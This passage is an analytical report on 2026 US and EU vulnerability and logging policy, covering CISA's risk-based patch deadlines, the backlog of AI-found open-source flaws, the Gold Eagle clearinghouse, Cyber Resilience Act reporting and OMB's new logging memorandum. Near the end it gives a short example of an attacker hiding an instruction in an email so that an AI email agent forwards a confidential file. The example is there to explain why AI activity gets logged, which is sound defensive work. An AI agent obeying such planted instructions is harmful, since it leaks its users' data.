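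The consequences of missing a deadline are also unclear. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA has promised to monitor compliance with the new directive and help agencies that need it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies assess their risks properly instead of ticking boxes, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce.

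### Objections

#### Too few people

Beardsley thinks the faster deadlines are necessary but is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Erik Nost, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that typically only large agencies and companies have the resources to patch this fast, and that smaller ones will struggle. The Trump administration's cuts to civilian agencies' staff and budgets make the deadlines harder to meet.

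Butera replied that CISA had discussed the deadlines with several agencies beforehand and had chosen three days rather than 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage it. CISA can also help with the analysis that triage requires. This answer is reasonable for a large agency with a central patching tool and a team on call, but less convincing for a small one, where the same two or three people may have to save the evidence, test the patch, install it and write the report over a weekend. The trial provides little evidence that small agencies can meet the deadline, because CISA studied a large one.

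#### Not knowing what is exposed

CISA leaves agencies to answer only one of the four questions, whether a system is exposed, but that can be difficult. An agency that has forgotten about an old server will not label it as exposed, so the deadlines for fixing the server's flaws will be too long or pass unnoticed. CISA's own scans can find some of these machines, and the directive requires agencies to confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter.

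Even with a complete inventory, people could disagree about which systems count as exposed. runZero gives the example of a zero-day that makes a firewall let all traffic through. It is unclear whether the previously protected machines behind the firewall now count as exposed if nobody is known to have used the zero-day. The definition also appears to leave out internal systems that process files from the internet, such as the hospital document reader described earlier. Flaws in these systems would have longer deadlines, although FedRAMP's rules would count them as reachable.

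#### Relying on CISA's answers

CISA supplies the other three answers, so a hundred agencies don't each have to analyse the same flaw, but a single mistake affects them all. If an exposed flaw gives attackers partial control and CISA wrongly says that exploiting it can't be automated, every agency has 60 days to fix it instead of 14. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* warns that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard for an organisation to verify. The deadlines are maximums, so an agency that doubts an answer can act sooner, but one that is short of staff has little reason to check the answers.

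The alert also objects that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. This matters less for KEV flaws, which always have a clear remedy. For other difficult cases, the guidance tells agencies to contact CISA. That may work for occasional exceptions, but probably not if AI causes many flaws to become public before vendors can fix them.

#### Listing flaws too late

Some of the KEV catalog's lag behind attackers comes from CISA's own checks. In runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, Beardsley explains that staff had to verify the exploitation and the remedy, and confirm that the incident mattered to federal interests. In one case, attackers were already using a flaw in LiteSpeed's plugin for web-hosting servers in May, at least two weeks before CISA added it to the catalog on 15 June.

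The directive partly allows for this. Agencies have three days to fix an exposed flaw that gives attackers total control and whose exploitation can be automated, even if CISA never lists it. The LiteSpeed flaw gives total control, but only to an attacker who already has some access to the server. If CISA had judged that attackers could not automate the exploit, an agency with an exposed server would have had a 14-day deadline and no duty to check for an intruder until CISA listed the flaw.

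Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) describes an argument by Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco's security research group, Talos, that organisations should also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It could raise a flaw's priority before the first known attack, which the catalog cannot do. It would be awkward as the basis for a legal deadline because the score keeps changing, but an agency could use it to choose which flaws with a 14-day deadline to fix first.

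#### The inside of the network

The directive requires agencies to patch fastest at the edge of their networks, where outsiders can reach their systems. CISA's reason, quoted by Help Net Security, is that attackers who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and poorly configured systems rather than software flaws, a method known as "living off the land". Better configuration, stricter login requirements and dividing the network into separate parts do more to stop this than faster patching.

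That fairly describes how attackers have behaved when exploits were expensive, but Anthropic's experiment showed that AI can now cheaply exploit flaws that give an ordinary Windows user full control of a machine. Under the directive, an agency could leave such a flaw unpatched on an internal computer for 60 days, or until the next major upgrade if attackers cannot automate the whole attack. Most agencies will presumably install Microsoft's monthly updates well before then. The risk is greater for specialised internal software that rarely gets an update, where an agency might use this permission to leave a flaw open for years.

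## Getting AI-found flaws repaired

A deadline for installing a patch is useful only once the patch exists. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had released fixes for 629. Some of the flagged flaws are not real and many are minor, but much of the gap exists because AI has sped up finding flaws far more than checking and repairing them.

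### From a report to a release

Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software. Its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, are often volunteers, and most of the work on a reported flaw falls to them. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool that countless other programs use to transfer data over the internet. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg lists what each report involves:

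- checking that the claim is true
- judging how much it matters
- writing a patch
- finding out when the bug entered the code
- writing an advisory that explains the problem to the public
- discussing all this with the researcher and the rest of the security team

The project then has to release a new version that contains the fix.

Stenberg wrote in May that the reports were better than ever and that handling them took up almost every working day. He said the backlog would grow if the team fell behind, and that an uncontrolled list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll". Many projects have fewer people to do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report on 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

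After an open-source component is fixed, the developers of each program that includes it must adopt the new version before their users can install the fix. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes how IBM and Red Hat modelled a flaw in JAXB, a component that Java programs use to exchange data. They estimated that the flaw could affect 285,000 applications and that fixing them separately could take 5.7 million hours of engineering work in total, or 20 hours per application. Red Hat sells support for open-source software, so it benefits from a high estimate. But the two companies also cite a study in which organisations took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in their third-party components.

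### Project Glasswing's figures

Anthropic scans open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview and other models. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many findings have reached each stage, and *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines the counts. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What the count includes |
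|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have checked |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | Findings the firms judged real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers, with or without an outside check |
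| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Flaws that maintainers have fixed, whether or not users have installed the fix |

Findings do not all pass through the same stages. Outside firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the 5,087 findings reported by November. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false. More than 4,000 other confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers through the firms. Some were duplicates or bugs already reported by others, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms also hold back many real flaws because they lack the capacity to report them.

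Based on the two sets of figures, Anthropic's models added about 2,800 candidates a month between May and November. The firms reviewed about 830 a month, Anthropic reported about 650, and maintainers patched about 100. The number of reported but unpatched findings therefore tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them.

The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, some had only just arrived, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without an advisory. However, there is little sign that patching has sped up much. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, which works out to about 90 a month before then and 115 a month afterwards.

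Anthropic reported in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because these companies did not have to report flaws to volunteers and wait. The comparison is imperfect because the update does not break down the 2,100 flaws by severity.

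The dashboard also excludes flaws that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found in their own software. After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

#### The dispute over the number of fixes

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and said the result looked like "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeated that figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

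The ledger omits most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference from the dashboard's 629. Garrity's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. It attributes 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, and a published CVE usually comes with a fix, although some of these may fall outside the ledger. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who had never received most of the candidates.

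Garrity's criticism of the delays is more convincing. The number of findings that the ledger marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else, possibly an attacker, will find the same flaw.

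Claude also rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did, as in the studies of AI severity ratings described earlier. Of the flaws both rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Such ratings are a poor guide for a volunteer deciding which report to open first.

VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs. This could be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers or because users installed the fixes in time, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

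### Sending unchecked reports to maintainers

By May, Anthropic was sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects that opt in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck in the company's work. Projects that join receive the models' reports directly and check them themselves, without waiting for an outside check.

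Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that in an early trial, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report that came with a working exploit was especially useful because an engineer could verify it immediately.

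curl's experience was less encouraging. As Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts, the project received 45 reports of security flaws in a single email on 5 November. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The advice in the last report would have created the very flaw it warned about.

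These results are consistent with the trial, which covered only findings the scanner rated high or critical. The scanner rated one of curl's findings medium and the rest low, and curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. The reports identified 41 real problems, but curl's maintainers had to do the sorting that outside firms would otherwise have done, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

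Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The limit is sensible, but it means the service offers little to the projects furthest behind.

curl has also changed how it handles minor flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report those of low or medium severity in public, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, so that anyone can help with the repair. Attackers can read those reports too, perhaps several weeks before curl releases a fix. The trade is reasonable for a trivial flaw, provided that the person reporting it has judged its severity correctly.

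### The American clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury leads the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, and with the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

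The order gives the clearinghouse three jobs: to coordinate scanning so that participants do not all search the same code, to find and confirm flaws, and to prioritize and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

The 30 days ended on 2 July, and the White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials would not name the companies involved. One official said that engineers from industry and government were working to "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws. But *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the administration had not yet explained who would run Gold Eagle day to day, or how it would protect sensitive data and work with CISA's existing programmes.

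CISA and the Treasury addressed the last of these by launching a tool for receiving reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the tool helps validate incoming reports and remove duplicates. A report that meets the requirements opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) share management of the tool, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

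This is progress on intake, but ExecutiveGov's account gives no figure for flaws fixed, so it does not show whether the promised engineers have made a difference. In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

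The order also does little to pay for repairs. It directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI to detect flaws, which is already the fastest part of the process. It has no similar provision for open-source maintainers.

Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out that the main legal protections for sharing this kind of information, under a 2015 law, were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A company invited to join at launch could therefore count on only 11 weeks of protection unless Congress extended the law.

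### The European reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products that connect to networks. Its first major duty for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change from mostly voluntary information sharing to hard legal requirements.

A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in a product it sells in the EU, meaning one with reliable evidence of malicious use. ComplexDiscovery says the report goes to the designated national response team and ENISA at the same time. According to the guide *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it learns of the exploitation. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround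 becoming available.

Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Act extends the reporting duty to open-source "stewards", organisations that support the development of open-source products, to the extent that they are involved in that development.

ENISA built and runs the website for these reports, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries, but can delay doing so on security grounds in exceptional cases. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025.

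ENISA's Single Reporting Platform was still not live in late June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), and it opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to the same site's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Many of the people who needed the platform may not have known it existed. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. These findings cover preparation and do not show how many manufacturers have reported on time since September.

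| | Gold Eagle | Cyber Resilience Act reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Compulsory for manufacturers that sell in the EU |
| Flaws covered | Any that participants choose to submit | Only those that attackers already exploit |
| Deadlines | None | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| Who receives reports | CISA and its partners | A national response team and ENISA |
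| Help with repairs | Promised | None |

The European reporting duty covers few of the flaws in the backlog. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic, manufacturers could be required to report only the two known to be under attack. The duty also sets no deadline for repairs. The Act's broader rules, which require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay, apply from 11 December 2027.

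### Risks of a central list

The best argument for a clearinghouse is that it would remove duplicate reports. If three AI companies find the same flaw in curl, one combined report saves Stenberg's team from reading two more. But somebody has to check and combine the reports. Six outside firms reviewed about 830 of Anthropic's candidate flaws a month while 2,800 arrived. If Gold Eagle took in findings from several AI companies and relied on people to check each one, maintainers might wait longer for reports.

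CISA has reduced that risk by making Gold Eagle an additional channel, so finders can still report flaws directly to maintainers. However, Gold Eagle can't remove duplicates among reports it never receives.

A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would also be valuable to a thief, who could attack systems without first finding the flaws. Anthropic limits what its public ledger reveals by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the details. This lets it prove later what it had found without disclosing the flaw in the meantime. Hashes would not help a clearinghouse much in recognising duplicates, because two descriptions of the same bug produce different hashes unless the descriptions are identical. Gold Eagle therefore needs the details themselves, which a thief could use.

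The European platform carries less of this risk because it collects only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. A leak could still reveal them to many more attackers before a patch exists, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the agency is responsible for protecting the information. The danger also exists outside governments, since Anthropic has tens of thousands of findings that it has not reported to anyone.

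### Raising repair capacity

#### AI-written patches

The 2,100 repairs by Claude Security's customers are the best evidence that AI can help write patches. A person must review and approve every patch before the customer can apply it, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

curl's experience shows why that review matters and why it limits the gain. Stenberg found that a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but that a maintainer more often had to work through a long report and write the fix. The report that recommended a harmful change could have made curl less secure if someone had applied it automatically.

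Outsiders who offer finished patches also need the maintainers' trust. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says that after creating and testing the fix, the tricky part was working with the projects. Maintainers have good reason to be careful. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a file-compression tool, planted a hidden way into other people's systems.

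AI-written patches save the most time when a company owns the code, has good automated tests and employs people who can approve the change.

#### Paid maintainers

Maintainers' labour is the scarcest, and paying them adds more of it. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies to help maintainers sort through the large number of reports and fix the flaws. The Atlantic Council called this "a genuine start" and argued that other programmes should get similar support.

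The sum is small for the task. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, it would come to about $18,000 each, well short of a developer's annual salary. Anthropic has also given $4 million directly to open-source security organisations and announced a further $35 million in credits for using its models. Maintainers can use credits to find flaws or draft patches, but not to cover their living expenses.

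Paying one maintainer is not always enough. Stenberg works on curl full time and still spent almost every day on security reports. A project in that position needs two more people who know the code well, and training them takes time.

#### Wider access to models

Anthropic is building Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into security products. Users of these products receive a specific result, such as a suggested patch, but can't instruct the model to write an exploit. This lets more defenders use a powerful model with less risk of misuse.

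Finding flaws with AI will help most where the defender can change the code. Executive Order 14409 asks CISA to make advanced models easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which mostly run software that other people wrote. A hospital that finds a flaw in its records system can shield the system or report the flaw, but it usually has to wait for the vendor's patch. If thousands of such organisations begin scanning, vendors and maintainers will receive more reports, many of them about the same flaws.

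#### Memory-safe code

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust leave fewer new flaws to repair because they prevent common errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory. About two-thirds of the CVEs Anthropic has published in its ledger are memory errors, which suggests a large benefit.

Stenberg gives a much lower estimate for curl, which is written in C, a language without these protections. He estimates that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 flaws that the project had confirmed in 2026. The rest were other kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's higher share may partly reflect its method, since memory errors often crash the program and so are easier to demonstrate. Rust's protection is incomplete, because programmers can switch parts of it off. The ledger includes a memory error in Firecracker, a program that Amazon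 wrote mainly in Rust.

AI has made translating old code much cheaper. This autumn somebody used AI agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a few weeks, reportedly for $8,600. During roughly the same period, curl's maintainers fixed a little over 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version has none of those fixes. Its owner would need maintainers to keep up with such changes for years.

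## The American rules on security logs

Attackers may exploit a flaw before it is repaired, and logs may be the system owner's only way to find out. On 22 May 2026 OMB, the White House budget office, replaced the rules on which logs federal agencies must keep and for how long. Agencies may now discard logs sooner, but they must be able to detect and reconstruct an attack with the logs they keep.

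### What a log records

A log is a computer's automatic record of events in a system. One entry might show that a payroll clerk's account logged in to a file server at 02:14 from an unfamiliar address, and the next that it copied 4,000 files. A security team that saw both entries would want to check, though the clerk could be working late in a hotel. *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), by OMB's acting director at the time, lists what an entry should contain where applicable, including an accurate time, the device, the network addresses at both ends of the connection, the user and the command that the user ran.

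Logs help defenders notice an intruder during an attack and work out afterwards what the intruder did. Faster attacks make both uses more valuable. If an attacker can steal files within an hour of first logging in, software has to check new log entries as they arrive to stop the theft. And if more attackers get in before a patch exists, agencies will have more intrusions to investigate. The forensic triage that CISA now requires for some flaws also relies heavily on logs.

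Some intruders go unnoticed for months. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median detection time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in the previous report. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these long operations, and notes that other groups prioritise speed.

### Why OMB dropped the 2021 rule

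The earlier memorandum, M-21-31, followed the SolarWinds incident, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate it. OMB ranked types of log by how useful they were for detecting threats and gave agencies two years, until August 2023, to collect all of them. For designated categories, the rule called for keeping logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

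Agencies also had to keep packet captures, which are copies of the data crossing a network, for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to detect a breach within that time, so the copies were not always worth their cost. In the median intrusion in Mandiant's latest figures, the first copies would have been deleted 11 days before anyone detected the breach.

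The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the final deadline. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the old rule with immediate effect. Vought, OMB's current director, wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

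Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, called the new memorandum "a practical reset" in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*. Chris Henderson of the security company Huntress complained that the old rule ignored how important each system was. This is slightly unfair, because Young had told agencies to start with their most important systems, but the rule did eventually require the same types of log everywhere.

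Keeping less data saves money, but it doesn't fix a shortage of analysts. Federal News Network reports that, besides the difficulty of storage, agencies told GAO they were short of staff, had technical problems with logging and could not easily share information about threats.

### What the logs must make possible

The new memorandum, M-26-14, applies to agencies' own systems and to those that contractors run for them, but not to national security systems or certain military and intelligence ones. Its first objective, *continuous event monitoring*, means watching activity in real time, flagging anything unusual and responding promptly. The second, which OMB calls *threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics*, covers the work after a known or suspected break-in. Threat hunters look for intruders who may have set off no alert.

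The logs must support 11 activities, which fall into three groups:

| Purpose | What the logs must let an agency do |
|---|---|
| Record | Identify who did something<br>Trace both ends of a connection<br>See which data someone opened, changed or destroyed<br>See changes to users' privileges<br>See which machines someone added, changed or removed |
| Detect | Monitor suspicious activity that security tools report<br>Look for known traces of attackers<br>Look for unusual behaviour<br>Raise automatic alerts for all the activities in this table |
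| Reconstruct | Work out how much data an incident affected, and what kind<br>Work out how the attacker got in and moved around |

Agencies can choose which logs to keep, as long as the logs support all 11 activities. This makes the rule harder to audit. An inspector can easily check whether an agency keeps a certain type of log, but may need to stage an attack to learn whether the logs would reveal an intruder's route.

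OMB also requires agencies to synchronise their systems' clocks to a traceable time source. If the file server in the earlier example ran ten minutes slow, the clerk's account might seem to have copied the files before it logged in. Agencies may store logs in several places, provided that their main security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, can readily use them all.

#### Searchable and retrievable

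Agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months after creation and retrievable for at least a year. "Searchable" means that analysts can use the data immediately, without preparing it first. "Retrievable" data needs at least one extra step, such as copying it from an archive into analysis software. M-26-14 doesn't limit how long that step may take.

The archive is still useful. If investigators learn in December that an internet address belongs to an attacker, an agency can check whether any of its machines contacted that address the previous January. The FedScoop opinion piece *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* gives such checks as one reason to keep logs for a full year.

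### The maturity levels and their dates

OMB gave CISA 90 days to publish a logging reference architecture, a guide to designing a system that meets the memorandum's requirements. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, the last day allowed, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Agencies' deadlines run from that date. Agencies had to submit a logging plan within 90 days, by 18 November, and must then move up a scale of maturity levels.

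| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 18 December 2026 | 16 February 2027 | 6 July 2027 | None |
| Share of assets in the central inventory | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of inventoried assets with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of baseline requirements that useful alerts cover | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Searchable for | No minimum | No minimum | 3 months | 6 months |
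| Retrievable for | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Protection | Storage only | Encryption in storage | Encryption in storage and transit, with regular integrity checks | Encryption, temporary access rights and two approvals for retiring logs |

A system is rated at the level of its weakest element. If it meets every other Level 3 requirement but keeps logs for only six months, it is at Level 1.

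In the memorandum, 50% is the upper end of the alert range for Level 1, so a system with only a few useful alerts could qualify. Swish's *The LRA is Here and the Clock is Ticking!* (2026), from a company that sells help with these plans, incorrectly gives 50% as the threshold.

The coverage percentages are also less demanding than they look, because the second applies only to assets that the first has counted:

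share of all assets with the required logs = share in the inventory × share of those with logs

At Level 1, an agency can have usable logs from as little as 35% of its equipment (0.70 × 0.50). The minimum rises to 64% at Level 2, 81% at Level 3 and about 90% at Level 4. An agency that reports 90% for both measures in July may therefore have no usable logs from almost a fifth of its equipment.

#### Two answers on six months

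Appendix B of the memorandum sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs for every agency. Appendix C, which contains the maturity levels, requires three months at Level 3 and six only at Level 4, which no agency has a deadline to reach. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, argues that agencies reporting Level 3 must still meet the six-month minimum. Barmettler works for Swish, which has an interest in agencies buying more, but this is the natural reading of "minimum".

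However, the six-month rule has no deadline of its own. An agency short of money could reach Level 3 on time with three months of searchable logs and leave the rest for later. OMB could prevent this by moving the six-month requirement to Level 3 or setting a deadline for Appendix B.

The deadlines may be too optimistic. Agencies have 320 days from the architecture's release to reach Level 3. That is less than half the time M-21-31 allowed for its top level, and most agencies missed that earlier deadline. The new task is smaller, and many agencies have already built part of what they need. But Level 1 is due only 30 days after the plans, so agencies will have little time to buy or install anything they identify as missing.

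### An intrusion found after seven months

Suppose an attacker breaks into an agency on 1 March 2027 and the security team finds out on 1 October. How much the team can search at once depends on which rule the agency has followed:

| Rule | Searchable at once | In the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix B minimum | April to September | March |
| Level 3 minimum | July to September | March to June |
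| M-21-31, for the categories it covered | The whole intrusion | Nothing |

Under the Appendix B minimum, the team can immediately see six months of the attacker's activity but not the break-in. By April the attacker might have been using an employee's account, so the team could mistake the attack for a simple case of a stolen password. If it only changed the password, it could miss the unpatched server through which the attacker got in. The team should therefore retrieve the March logs before deciding how the attack began, and make sure that no automatic process deletes them. Otherwise, the oldest could disappear five months later.

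The choice between three and six months of searchable logs also matters in more ordinary cases than a seven-month intrusion. An espionage intrusion of median length, 122 days, would fall entirely within six months of logs, but an agency with three months would have to retrieve the logs for roughly the first month, which includes the break-in. This is a strong reason to treat Appendix B as the real requirement.

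### CISA's advice on using the logs

CISA warns in the architecture that collected logs may be unusable because entries arrive too late, lack important details or have unreliable times. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes a common design in which all logs go into one analysis platform. The design becomes expensive as the volume of logs grows, and if the platform simplifies entries on arrival and keeps the only lasting copy, investigators lose the original detail. CISA prefers collecting logs in whatever way suits each source and then processing them through shared systems. It also tells agencies to protect those systems, because an intruder who controls them can switch off detection or alter the evidence.

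#### AI as an analyst

CISA discusses using AI to spot unusual activity, rank alerts and help reconstruct events, but does not require agencies to use it. To reach the top level under the old rule, M-21-31, agencies did have to install tools that use machine learning and AI to detect unusual user behaviour. M-26-14 directed CISA to discuss uses of AI in the architecture, but its own maturity levels mention AI only at Level 4, as an example of an advanced technique for improving detection.

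CISA treats an AI tool's output as "derived data", not as an authoritative record of events. An agency should preserve the link between the output and the original log entries, along with enough information for someone else to reproduce or challenge the result. If a model analyzes 10,000 login records and identifies a particular account as the attacker's way in, an analyst must be able to check this against the records. The tool must not alter the evidence, and a person should review any action with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences.

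Keeping the original log entries is sensible because models often make mistakes when they assess software flaws. It also limits how much AI can reduce storage costs, since an agency cannot replace the entries with a model's summary.

#### AI as a source of logs

According to Barmettler, CISA also wants agencies to log their own AI systems, including users' prompts, the models' standing instructions and outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and which version of a model produced them. Suppose an AI agent that sorts incoming email forwards a confidential file to a stranger. An ordinary log might show only that the agent's account sent the file. With the prompts, an investigator could find out whether an employee asked for this or an attacker hid an instruction in an email.

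### Cost and privacy

For the same volume of logs, halving the time in active storage should cut the most expensive part of the bill by about half. But the volume will probably grow, because agencies now have to cover more kinds of equipment and record what their AI systems do. Henderson warned that federal budgets change slowly and that many agencies may struggle to pay for central storage and analysis software soon.

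CISA offers agencies a free shared log-analysis service. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Looks to Scale SIEM as a Service Across Federal Agencies*, officials are designing the service to meet the requirements of M-26-14 as delivered. They also want to use it to spot attacks that affect several agencies at once. CISA already runs related software for 94 agencies and would like to offer the service to all of them, but it has a backlog of agencies waiting to join and is still adding staff, so some may not get access in time for the first deadlines. An intrusion or outage in the shared service could also affect monitoring at many agencies.

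Logs are sensitive because they show which employee opened which file and when, and recorded prompts may contain whatever a member of the public typed into an agency's chatbot. OMB told CISA to include guidance on preventing logs from capturing data unlawfully and on protecting the data they do capture. CISA advises agencies to collect no more than they need and to remove sensitive details before sharing logs. Agencies must still keep enough detail to identify who did something, because that is one of the 11 activities.

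After a known or suspected break-in, agencies must also give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. M-21-31 imposed a similar duty. The shorter retention period reduces the privacy risk somewhat, because it leaves fewer old records to misuse or steal.

### Equipment that keeps no logs

M-26-14 covers operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps) and the "internet of things" (which includes cameras and building sensors). Many of these devices, especially older ones, cannot produce logs. CISA suggests recording their activity at a gateway or monitoring the network around them. A network monitor could record a command sent to a pump, but it would miss a change made at the pump's own control panel.

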